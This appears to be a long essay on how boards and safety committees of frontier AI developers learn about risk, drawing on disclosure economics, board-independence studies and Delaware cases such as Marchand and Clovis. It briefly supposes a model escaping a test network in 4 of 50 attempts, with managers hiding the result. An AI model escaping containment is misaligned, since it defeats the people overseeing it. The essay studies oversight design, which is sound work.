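Directors fare much better in models where managers can withhold evidence but not fake it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can say as much or as little as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way, so he discloses the number.

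The same argument applies to risk. Suppose managers whose risk is above 0.5 keep quiet. The board then estimates any silent manager's risk at 0.75, the average for the group. Managers with risks between 0.5 and 0.75 now look worse than they are, so they produce their evidence. That raises the average among those still silent to 0.875, more managers speak up, and the process continues until only the manager with the highest risk has nothing to gain by speaking. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, and called the buyer's attitude one of "extreme skepticism".

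The lesson for a committee is to treat a missing test result as a bad one and refuse to approve a release without it. This rule is easy to adopt, but it works only if the evidence is hard to fake, the board can check it easily, and the board knows that management has it. Grossman set aside information that is hard to explain. A doctor could tell a patient about his contribution to the study of ulcers, but the patient might need four years of medical school to understand it. A director looking at raw test logs may be in a similar position.

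Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. For example, if ten test results have risk readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a briefing paper has room for only the three lowest, those three average about 0.18, while all ten average 0.5. A director who takes the three as a fair sample will badly underestimate the risk, but one who knows that there were ten can correct for this by assuming that the other seven are worse than anything in the paper.

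Grossman proposed a warranty for claims that buyers cannot check at all. If a seller refuses to pay for breakdowns, buyers have reason to suspect that the product breaks down. The equivalent for a developer might be executive pay that the company can take back if a released model causes a serious incident. But a warranty reassures buyers only if the seller can cover the damage, and an executive's bonus would be too small to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

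### Tests the board does not know about

Milgrom assumed that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He mentioned dropping this assumption but did not pursue the idea. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing the company's earnings. One is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose. Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) developed the same idea and found that managers disclose only part of what they know under these conditions.

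In a simple version, the risk is still between 0 and 1, but the manager now wants the board to think it is as low as possible. With probability *q*, the company has run a test that reveals the risk. A manager without a result cannot prove that they don't have one. A manager with a result shows it if the risk is below some cut-off *c*, and otherwise claims not to have one.

When the board hears nothing, there are two possibilities. Either there was no test, which has probability 1 − *q* and an average risk of 0.5, or the manager is hiding a result, which has probability *q*(1 − *c*) and an average risk of (1 + *c*)/2. The cut-off is the point where showing the result and hiding it leave the board with the same estimate. Setting *c* equal to the weighted average of the two possibilities gives

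*c* = (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*.

If the board thinks there is a 75% chance that the company ran the test, the cut-off is two-thirds. Managers hide the worst third of results, and in half of the cases where they report nothing, no test was run. The board assumes a risk of 0.67 whenever managers report nothing, whether they are hiding a risk of 0.95 or never ran the test. Even when the board is 99% sure that a test took place, managers can hide roughly the worst 9% of results, which are the ones a safety committee is meant to see.

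Managers also withhold bad results when disclosure has a downside for them, even if the board knows that a result exists. Suppose that putting a bad finding in writing is as unpleasant for the manager as 0.1 of extra perceived risk, perhaps because the document could turn up in a lawsuit. Managers with risks above 0.8 then say nothing.

The practical remedy is to give the board a list of every test that staff start, including those they abandon or rerun. The list doesn't need to include results, because a board that knows a test took place can treat a missing result as bad news. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. The list is only useful if managers can't edit it, which is one argument for giving the board a source of information that managers don't control.

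### Managers who do not know the risk

All of this assumes that somebody in the company knows *r*. With frontier models, that is often false. The 4 escapes in 50 attempts from the earlier example are compatible, by the usual statistical methods, with a true escape rate from about 3% to 19%, so even an honest manager could not give the board a precise figure. Nobody knows how the rate in a test translates into damage outside it, either. A board that treats every gap in the evidence as concealment would often be wrong.

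Managers' ignorance is also partly a choice. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender has to acquire the information before passing it on. If learning costs money, a manager who can credibly say only "low" or "high" has little reason to pay for more detailed information.

Requiring managers to disclose every test result can discourage them from testing, which complicates the case for a test list. When managers can hide bad results, they have a reason to test because they can report only the good ones. When they must disclose everything, a board whose estimate is 0.5 before the test will still have an estimate of 0.5 on average afterwards. Managers then expect no gain from testing, so even a small cost is a reason not to do it. A committee that insists on seeing all results therefore probably also needs the power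 to decide which tests the company runs.

### Why a tougher board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) showed that making a board more independent, the usual remedy when it is too close to management, can leave it less informed. In the model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also interfere more effectively. An independent board interferes more, so he may decide to tell it less.

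In a much-simplified version of the trade-off, suppose good advice is worth 2 to the chief executive, he loses 10 if he is overruled, and an informed board overrules him with probability *p*. He talks to the board if 2 is greater than 10*p*, so *p* must be below 20%. Now compare two committees, each facing 100 dangerous plans. The first would overrule 15% of the plans it understood, so the chief executive tells it about all of them and it stops 15. The second would overrule half, so he tells it nothing and it stops none. The numbers are invented, but they show how a stricter committee could prevent less.

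One response is to make the committee's advice more valuable to managers. If Paul Christiano's background in alignment research makes him useful to OpenAI's managers, they have a reason to bring him problems early. Another is to separate advice from control, and Adams and Ferreira compared single boards with two-board systems. But a committee that monitors managers without advising them gives them nothing in return for candour, so it depends much more on rules about what they must disclose.

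The model also fits such rules badly because it assumes the chief executive decides what to share, whereas an audit committee still hears from the outside auditor after a strict member replaces a friendly one. Even if a friendly board is best for shareholders, who benefit from good advice, it may be too lenient if most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, warn more generally that a definite answer from a model of boards may come from the model's particular assumptions.

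A tough board can distort executives' decisions as well as their reports. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and co-authors in which the board cannot see how good a project is and judges the chief executive by what he does. If the board dismisses chief executives who undertake no project, some will go ahead with one they know to be bad. A board that fires people for missing launch dates could similarly end up with unsafe launches.

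### How a successful chief executive gets a weaker board

The models described so far take the board's membership as given. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) argue that a board's independence comes from bargaining, open or tacit, between the directors and the chief executive whenever there are seats to fill.

Adams and colleagues describe a model in which directors revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability after seeing how the company performs. They then either replace him or negotiate with him over his pay and the make-up of the board. If he stays, they decide whether to pay for more information about him, and may still fire him because of what they learn. A more independent board is more likely to pay for that information. The chief executive wants to keep his job, so he prefers a board that won't look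 too closely. If he has done well, he is hard to replace and can negotiate for a board of that kind.

The directors give way on independence before pay because they start at the level of independence they think best, where a small first concession hardly matters to them. If they lose *d*² by moving a distance *d* from that level, they lose only 0.01 by moving 0.1, but the full 0.1 by granting a pay rise of 0.1. So a board can lose its independence through a series of appointments that each looked harmless, without any director being bribed or deceived. Adams and colleagues cite several statistical studies that are broadly consistent with the model.

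In a model by Warther, directors themselves hold back. Each director has some private information about the chief executive, but a director who voices doubts and turns out to be in the minority risks losing their board seat. Several directors could therefore have the same worry without knowing that the others share it.

This suggests taking committee appointments out of the chief executive's control and making them before he becomes hard to replace. Anthropic's trust partly does this. OpenAI's agreement with California has a gap over the removal of committee members, which matters more because the chief executive in the model bargains for seats.

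The model fits AI developers only loosely, for two reasons. First, its directors judge a chief executive's ability from profits, which reveal little about whether he handles dangerous AI systems carefully. A run of popular products could therefore lead to weaker oversight of safety. Second, Meta and xAI have controlling founders, which leaves little for the board and chief executive to bargain over.

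## Statistical studies of independent directors and committees

In economists' models, directors hear less when managers have something to hide. Statistical studies test parts of these models by comparing companies with different boards. The evidence that independence alone helps is mixed. The evidence is somewhat better for directors who know the subject, and for boards of companies that outsiders can easily learn about. Nearly all the evidence concerns accounts, profits and share prices, which are much easier to count than dangerous products.

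### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies choose their own directors, and often change them in response to trouble. Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, found that American companies with low profits tend to add independent directors. A simple comparison of profits between companies with more and fewer independent directors will therefore partly reflect which companies were already doing badly.

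Suppose there are 100 companies, half healthy and half troubled. Healthy companies earn 10%, troubled ones earn 4%, and an independent board adds two percentage points to either. If 40 of the troubled companies and 10 of the healthy ones have independent boards, those 50 companies earn 7.2% on average and the other 50 earn 8.8%. Comparing the averages makes independent boards look harmful, even though they help every company that has one.

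In a survey of research on boards, Hermalin and Weisbach distinguished two explanations for a correlation between boards and company results. Some companies may perform worse because they have the wrong board. Or each company may already have the board that suits it, while something else, such as the chief executive's ability, affects both the board and the results. In the second case, copying the boards of successful companies would not improve results.

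One partial solution is to pair each company with another of similar size in the same industry, though the two management teams may still differ in honesty. Another is to follow one company over time. Kim, Graham and Leary, in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, built a database for this kind of comparison, with more than 87,000 firm-years (one company observed for one year) between 1918 and 2011.

A third approach uses changes in the law. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, stock exchanges forced some companies to add independent directors, and Tosun's *Changes in Corporate Governance* compared these imposed changes with voluntary ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes a refinement that uses a placebo group of companies that could comply without replacing anyone, because the new definition reclassified their existing directors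 as independent. If these companies changed as much as those that had to find new directors, the new directors were probably not the cause.

### Fraud and misstated accounts

Beasley (1996), in *An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition*, compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 that had not. The companies without fraud had significantly higher percentages of outside directors, but having an audit committee made no significant difference. Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma (2004), in *Board Composition and Corporate Fraud*, examined US corporate fraud from 1978 to 2001 and found less of it where more independent directors sat on the board and its committees. These results may mean that outside directors deter fraud, but honest managers may also be more willing to accept them.

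Klein looked for milder manipulation at ordinary large companies. She started with accruals, the gap between a company's reported earnings and the cash from its operations. Some gap is normal, for instance when customers have not yet paid for their purchases. Klein estimated the normal gap from sales growth and fixed assets, using other companies in the same industry, and treated any difference from that estimate as a sign of manipulation. The measure is noisy because an unusual year also produces a difference, even when the company reports honestly.

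Klein's results changed between versions. In her working paper *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (2000), she used 687 observations of S&P 500 companies. She found more earnings manipulation where independent directors were not a majority of the audit committee, but no significant advantage for wholly independent committees. In simple comparisons, the difference appeared when committees were divided at 50% independent directors but not at 40% or 60%, so it could be a real threshold or luck. In the published article, Klein (2002) reported less manipulation where either the board or the audit committee was more independent, and a sharp rise in manipulation when companies reduced independence. Such changes within companies are better evidence than comparisons between companies, although managers who intend to manipulate earnings may first remove independent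 directors.

*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared 159 American companies that restated, or corrected, their published earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. The independence of the board and audit committee was unrelated to whether a company restated. This may be partly because independence varied little among audit committees, which averaged about 94% independent members in both groups, according to the paper's 2003 draft.

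Financial expertise, however, was associated with fewer restatements. In the draft, 44% of the companies that had not restated had an independent director with a background in accounting or corporate finance, against 18% of those that had. The probability of restating was 0.30 lower for companies with such an expert on the board, and 0.22 lower for those with one on the audit committee. Half the companies in the sample were chosen because they had restated, so these differences in probability are much larger than they would be among all companies. If 2% of all companies restate in a year, the raw percentages imply a rate of about 0.8% for companies with an expert and 2.9% for those without, which is a large difference in proportion but only about two percentage points.

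The draft also found that a chief financial officer sat on the audit committee at about 10% of the companies that had not restated and 2% of those that had. A manager on the committee can bring it information that outsiders lack. But the link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included other features of the board, so it is weak evidence for putting managers back on oversight committees.

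Restatements are an awkward measure of failure because a company can correct an error only after finding it or hearing about it from someone else. Regulators prompted 25 of the 159 restatements, and outside auditors prompted 15. The draft attributes the other 119 to the companies themselves, though in 47 of those cases nobody could tell who had started the process. *Voluntary vs. Forced Financial Restatements* (Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and Varma, 2009) found that among companies that restated, those with more independent boards and audit committees were more likely to do so voluntarily. A good committee could therefore prevent some restatements and cause others. Similarly, an AI developer whose committee insists on disclosure may report more safety incidents than a careless competitor.

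Independent directors may also help partly by paying for more auditing. *Board Characteristics and Audit Fees* (2002) found that Fortune 1000 companies with more independent boards paid higher audit fees, and argued that such boards demand more audit work. Directors also have their own reputations to protect. According to *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, directors of companies that had overstated their earnings lost 25% of their seats on other boards, and audit committee members lost more. Directors' pay may matter too. In *'No' to stock-based compensation for directors*, Jain, Adegbite and Nguyen studied its relation to accounting fraud, using American cases from 2005 to 2019.

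### Who finds fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also found more than the SEC. Employees were especially important in health care, where a whistleblower can collect part of the money the government recovers.

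This supports giving employees a way around their managers, but the sample contains only frauds that somebody found.

The same economists later estimated how much fraud goes undetected in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, and investors and regulators looked much harder at their old accounts. If Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, the extra frauds that emerged show roughly how many usually stay hidden. The economists concluded that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year.

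The method depends on Andersen's clients having been ordinary, and some independent evidence supports that. Agrawal and Chadha found that Andersen audited 13% of the companies that restated and 17% of those that did not, which is not a significant difference.

Hidden fraud also weakens the earlier studies. Agrawal and Chadha assumed that companies that had not restated their accounts had no serious accounting problem. If 10% of companies commit fraud and a third of that fraud is detected, about 11 of their 159 comparison companies had undetected fraud. This estimate is rough because many of those companies were fairly small. If hidden fraud is equally common under every kind of board, the studies understate the value of good boards. But if expert directors make fraud harder to find without making it rarer, the studies overstate the value of expertise.

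### Profits and the change in the law

Many studies have looked at overall company performance rather than just accounting fraud. Bhagat and Black compared large American companies over a long period and found that those with more independent boards did not perform better. They also found no evidence that struggling companies gained from adding independent directors.

Results vary by period and country. In American data, companies with more independent boards performed worse before 2002 but had better operating performance from 2003 to 2007. South Korea requires large companies to fill half of their board seats with outside directors. This rule and audit committees may have raised the market value of companies there.

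Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) offered a reason for such mixed results in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* They used the American rules that forced some companies to add outside directors, which largely avoids the problem of troubled companies choosing new boards. Performance improved after outsiders joined companies that were easy to learn about and got worse after they joined companies that were hard to learn about. This fits economic models in which a board's value depends on how much managers tell it. The average effect across both kinds of company could be close to zero even if outside directors matter a good deal at each.

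They used stock analysts' coverage and forecasts to measure how hard it was for outsiders to learn about a company. A company counted as easy to learn about if many analysts followed it and their profit forecasts were close together and accurate. This measures how well outsiders understand a company's business, which may have little to do with its safety. A frontier developer could be fairly easy to value and still very hard to check for dangerous capabilities. The finding is a reason for caution about filling a safety committee with outsiders who cannot get independent information, but it does not show how large the problem would be.

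### Banks in the financial crisis

The 2007–2008 financial crisis is closer to what a safety committee worries about, because banks had taken risks that looked profitable until they caused very large losses. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 large banks, brokerages and insurers in 30 countries. It compared board data from the end of 2006, before the worst losses, with share returns from January 2007 to September 2008. The average company lost 29% of its share value, and companies with more independent boards did worse.

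Boards with more outside directors had not taken more risk before the crisis, but they raised more new capital during it, when share prices were low. This made bankruptcy less likely, but it benefited lenders at the expense of existing shareholders. When Erkens and colleagues excluded companies that had raised capital, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer significant. Companies that raised more capital were less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis than similar companies.

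A study that looked only at share prices would therefore have counted some cautious boards as bad ones. An AI committee that delays a release could look equally bad by that measure, since shareholders bear the cost of the delay while the public gets most of the benefit. The study also defined independence very loosely, counting any director who was not a full-time employee, even one with close business ties to the company. Regulators' demands for capital may also explain some of the share issues.

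In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored risk management at 72 large American bank holding companies on six features. These companies held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. Four features concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: whether an independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

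Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, better profits and higher share returns during the crisis. They also had lower tail risk, which in this study means the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. In data from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next, even when each bank was compared only with itself in other years.

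That rules out permanent differences between banks as the explanation, but not changes in a bank's appetite for risk. A bank that became more cautious might appoint a powerful risk officer and sell its riskiest assets at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate. The simple correlation between the score and later tail risk was not statistically significant, so the finding depends on adjustments for size and other differences.

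For AI developers, the study is probably better evidence for a senior risk officer than for a board committee, because four of the six features measure the officer. It also shows that having a risk officer or committee does not guarantee seniority or financial expertise. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, but in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them. Over the whole period, the risk committee had no independent member with a financial background in about 69% of observations. Bad experience did not guarantee stronger controls either, since the banks with the highest tail risk in Russia's 1998 financial crisis improved their scores no more than other banks did afterwards.

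### Ties that the rules do not count

Many studies may find little effect from independence partly because they measure it badly. Official tests of independence ignore friendship, and directors often get their seats through friends. In a 2003 British survey, almost half of non-executive directors had got their role through personal contacts.

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at America's 100 largest companies from 1996 to 2005, such as a shared university, military service or home region. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were once social ties also counted. The boards that passed both tests paid chief executives less, linked pay more closely to performance and were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results.

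However, a shared background, such as work in the same industry, may reflect common expertise rather than friendship. AI safety is a small field in which many qualified people have studied or worked together, so excluding anyone with a social tie to management could leave a committee without technical knowledge. Agrawal and Chadha's results suggest that members' knowledge matters.

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) used the simpler test of whether a director joined before or after the chief executive took office. As the share of directors who joined afterward rose, boards became less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance, and the chief executive's pay rose without being tied more closely to results. The share of the board made up of independent directors who joined before the chief executive predicted the quality of oversight better than the usual measure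 of independence.

Long-serving chief executives have more directors who joined after them, and may have kept their jobs because they perform well. Statistical adjustments for tenure and past performance reduce this problem but don't remove it. The measure also treats every director who joins after the chief executive as an ally. Kolter, Nakasone and Christiano all joined OpenAI's safety committee while Altman was chief executive, so it would count all three as co-opted. It would be a mistake to treat this as a finding about any one of them, especially Christiano, who has published doubts about the industry, including OpenAI.

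### What directors do in meetings

Most studies infer what boards do from companies' results. For *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. About two-thirds of the issues in the minutes concerned supervising management, and the rest were closer to running the business.

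The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5% of issues. They asked for more information or an update on 8%, and took the initiative themselves on 8.1%. Directors did at least one of these things, or voted against the chief executive's position, in 63% of meetings. But on 99% of issues, managers gave the board only one option.

A low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret. Directors may be deferring to management, or managers may be withdrawing or changing proposals they expect the board to reject. Directors may also raise objections by phone before the meeting, which minutes usually leave out. Companies write their own minutes, often with lawyers in mind. The sample is also narrow because all eleven companies have the same large shareholder, and a private AI developer's board might behave differently.

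The single option is perhaps more worrying than the 2.5%. If managers recommend a release to a safety committee without a worked-out plan for a delay, members with doubts must design the alternative themselves. They could instead ask for several options in every release paper, such as limited access or another month of tests, with the remaining risk under each.

### Too few disasters to count

None of these studies measures rare catastrophic risk. Even Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of tail risk covers the worst 12 or 13 trading days of each year. Losses on those days are frequent enough to study and much milder than a disaster that destroys a company or harms people outside it. A committee could be good at preventing ordinary losses and still miss a danger that has never occurred.

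More data of the same kind would not easily solve this. Suppose that a company without a good safety committee has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a good committee halves the chance. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect), a study would need about 47,000 firm-years in each group, or 94,000 in all. Six frontier developers would take over 15,000 years to supply that many, and even the database that Kim, Graham and Leary built from nine decades of American business has fewer.

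Researchers would have to study something more common instead, such as failed containment tests or releases that a committee delayed. They would have to assume that committees which handle these cases well would also recognise a catastrophic danger. Developers would also have to record their near misses consistently and let outsiders see the records.

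## What court cases show about boards and their reports

A lawsuit covers only one board, but it can reveal the minutes and slides that show what directors saw. Many of the leading cases come from Delaware, where OpenAI's PBC and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated. The courts there decide whether directors could owe damages, and a board can do its job badly and still be far from liable. Most of the rulings answer a motion to dismiss, in which directors ask the court to end the case before either side has gathered evidence. The judge assumes at that stage that the shareholders' allegations are true, so the facts in these rulings are accusations that have not been tested at trial.

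### The duty of oversight

Before 1996, Delaware directors had to respond to bad news but had no clear duty to arrange for it to reach them. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) traced the older rule to a 1963 case about Allis-Chalmers, a maker of heavy equipment. In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing.

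Chancellor William Allen took a different view in the Caremark case of 1996. Caremark, a health care company, had pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors, which cost it about $250 million. Allen was only reviewing a proposed settlement of the shareholders' suit, under which the directors paid nothing, and he approved it. But he wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a reporting system reasonably designed to give them timely and accurate information. He made liability hard to prove because he thought this would make qualified people more willing to serve on boards.

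The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), a case about a bank that had paid $50 million after its employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. The court upheld the dismissal of the claims against fifteen present and former directors. Under its test, directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. A claim of the second kind usually alleges that the system produced warnings of wrongdoing, known as red flags, and that the directors ignored them.

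Laster extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day. David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's, and shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster reasoned that a board that meets six to ten times a year depends on what officers tell it, so officers must gather information in their own areas and either deal with red flags or report them upward. An officer might also have to report a particularly serious red flag in someone else's area. The court allowed the case against Fairhurst to proceed, but five weeks later it dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem once they learned of it.

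By the same reasoning, an officer in charge of AI safety who knowingly kept the four escapes in 50 attempts from the board could be liable even if the directors were not. The tester's manager would probably be too junior to count as an officer.

### Why shareholders rarely win

If directors harm a company, the right to sue them and any damages belong to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must first show that asking the board to sue would be futile. Under the test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2021), a judge considers the directors one at a time. Asking is futile if at least half of them gained personally from the misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or depend on someone who gained or faces such liability.

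The shareholder must also give specific reasons to think that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were failing in their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*. The distinction matters because Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, as most large ones do, but not for disloyalty. The courts treat a deliberate failure of oversight as disloyal.

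Boards have won cases even after terrible outcomes. In 2015 the Court of Chancery, which hears these suits first, dismissed one against the directors of General Motors, although the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths. GM had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the shareholders argued that it should have been better. The court also dismissed *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), in which managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee.

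A board that managers have misled usually has a good defence. That seems fair to the directors, but it leaves them under little legal pressure to find out whether their reports are reliable. It also gives shareholders' lawyers little reason to sue such boards, so court records are a poor guide to how often boards are misled.

A genuine warning may not count as a red flag. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), on that year's ruling for Boeing's directors, lists three conditions: the warning must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, directors must consciously ignore it, and it must relate closely to the harm that follows. If directors ignored a report of a model's escapes from a test network, and the model then helped someone make a biological weapon, shareholders who sued would probably fail because the report was not closely related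 to that harm.

The courts are also stricter about breaches of law than about business risks. In 2009 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, because taking risks is part of a bank's business. When safety testing was voluntary, a Delaware judge might have treated a hurried AI release as a business risk too. California's SB 53 may have changed this for large developers, because breaking their own published safety framework can now break the law. No Delaware court seems to have ruled on this.

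OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation, which has no shareholders. Investors could try to sue the PBC's directors, but any action against committee members who serve only the Foundation would probably have to come from an attorney general.

### The right to rely on reports

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute also fully protects a director, or a member of a board committee, who relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and other committees. This includes reports from outside advisers, if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the adviser's competence. Without such protection, directors would have to check every figure themselves, and few people would take the job.

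The best-known limit on directors' reliance on reports comes from *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who did not know the essential terms of the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that his talk was not a report under the statute protecting such reliance, and that directors may rely on reports in good faith but not blindly. The decision alarmed directors, and a year later Delaware began to let companies excuse them from damages for carelessness.

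In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court later listed ways shareholders can defeat a board's defense that it relied on an expert. They can show, for example, that the directors did not rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that failing to consider it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

Under these limits, directors of AI developers would still have a lot of room to rely on reports. They could probably rely on a written safety report from staff who had run the tests, even if it later turned out to be wrong. A chief executive's spoken assurance that "safety has signed off" would be more like the oral presentation to Trans Union's board. Directors might also lose the protection if the developer picked an outside evaluator for its leniency, because it would not have chosen the evaluator with reasonable care.

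### Blue Bell: a board that heard only good news

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015 listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through its plants and products. Eight people in Kansas and Texas fell ill, and three of them died. The company recalled everything it sold, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and had to accept an investment on terms that hurt its existing shareholders, one of whom sued.

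The Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) describes warnings that managers had received for years. In 2009 federal inspectors saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons at the Texas plant, and they found the problem again the next year. State inspectors repeatedly found faults at the Alabama plant. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, including repeated positives from an outside laboratory that suggested the company's cleaning was not working.

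According to the complaint, none of this reached the board. The laboratory reported positive samples from the Oklahoma plant twice in January 2014, but the minutes of a board meeting five days after the second report do not mention them. In April the directors did hear about "a good report" from a state environmental agency. In September the head of operations told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. That was the only time they discussed food safety before the recall.

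In February 2015 Texas health officials told the company they had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later, the day the company's own swabs tested positive, but did not discuss listeria. The directors first heard of the problem on 25 February, two days after a limited recall began. They left the response to management and a month later passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

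The Court of Chancery had dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and regular government inspections, and managers reported to the board on operations, so the lower court thought the shareholder was really complaining about how well the system worked. The Supreme Court disagreed because directors have a duty to try to keep the board informed, and those arrangements informed managers instead. Blue Bell had no committee for food safety, no regular time on the board's agenda for it and no rule about what managers had to pass on. Strine added that the duty would be meaningless if discussing operations with the board were enough, since managers do that at almost every board meeting.

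One director, Paul Kruse, knew about some of the problems. He was the chief executive and, from 2014, also the chairman, and federal inspectors had reported their findings to him directly. The other directors remained uninformed even though he sat on the board.

The case later settled, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. A settlement doesn't prove what directors knew, because defendants, and the insurers who often pay, may settle just to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

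Delaware's courts do not appear to have ruled on a board's oversight of AI safety, so applying the case to AI developers requires inference. Some shareholder suits about AI concern whether a company told investors the truth, rather than whether its directors had a way to learn about danger. In June 2025, for example, shareholders sued Apple in California, alleging that it had misled them about new AI features for Siri, its voice assistant.

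The closest AI equivalent of Blue Bell would be a company that depends on one family of models, tests them thoroughly, and does not require the results to be reported to its directors. Its lawyers would have trouble defending this by citing the number of tests it ran. The comparison is weaker for Google and Microsoft because they have many other businesses. Microsoft is also incorporated in Washington State rather than Delaware.

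However, a developer could meet the *Marchand* standard quite easily, because the court asked only whether the board had tried. A committee with a charter, a safety item on each quarter's agenda and a standard report from managers would probably be enough, even if the reports left out every escape. At Blue Bell, such a routine might have made it harder for managers to mention the good audit without the bad laboratory results, but would not have guaranteed the directors heard about both.

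### Clovis: expert directors and the wrong measure

Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market and three in development. The most promising was Roci, a lung cancer drug that Clovis was racing to get approved before Tagrisso, a competing drug from the much larger AstraZeneca. *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019) concerned a complaint that the directors had let managers report Roci's results in a way that the trial's rules did not allow.

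The main result was the response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. Clovis had chosen a standard protocol that, according to the shareholders, counted a response only if a later scan confirmed it. Managers allegedly added unconfirmed responses to the total. The shareholders pointed to labels and remarks in the board's own papers and compared them with Clovis's public statements. They did not claim that managers had hidden the unconfirmed responses from the board.

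| Period | What directors saw | What Clovis said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | 58%, with a comment that it would improve as patients had second and third scans | 58% |
| September to November 2014 | 63%, partly unconfirmed, beside a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso | A rate similar to Tagrisso's, then 67% |
| December 2014 to February 2015 | A forecast of less than 60%, and possibly less than 50% | The earlier rates, repeated in the annual report |
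| April 2015 | Between 37.1% and 53.3% for different groups of patients | 59%, in a medical journal |
| October to November 2015 | 46%, labelled as a mix of confirmed and unconfirmed | 60% |

A 2014 board paper also reported that only 80% of unconfirmed responses were later confirmed, which the directors could have used to make a rough check. If every response behind the 58% had still been unconfirmed, and 80% of them held up, the true rate would have been about 46%. The directors could have seen that the public figure was probably too high, but not how far the confirmed rate would eventually fall.

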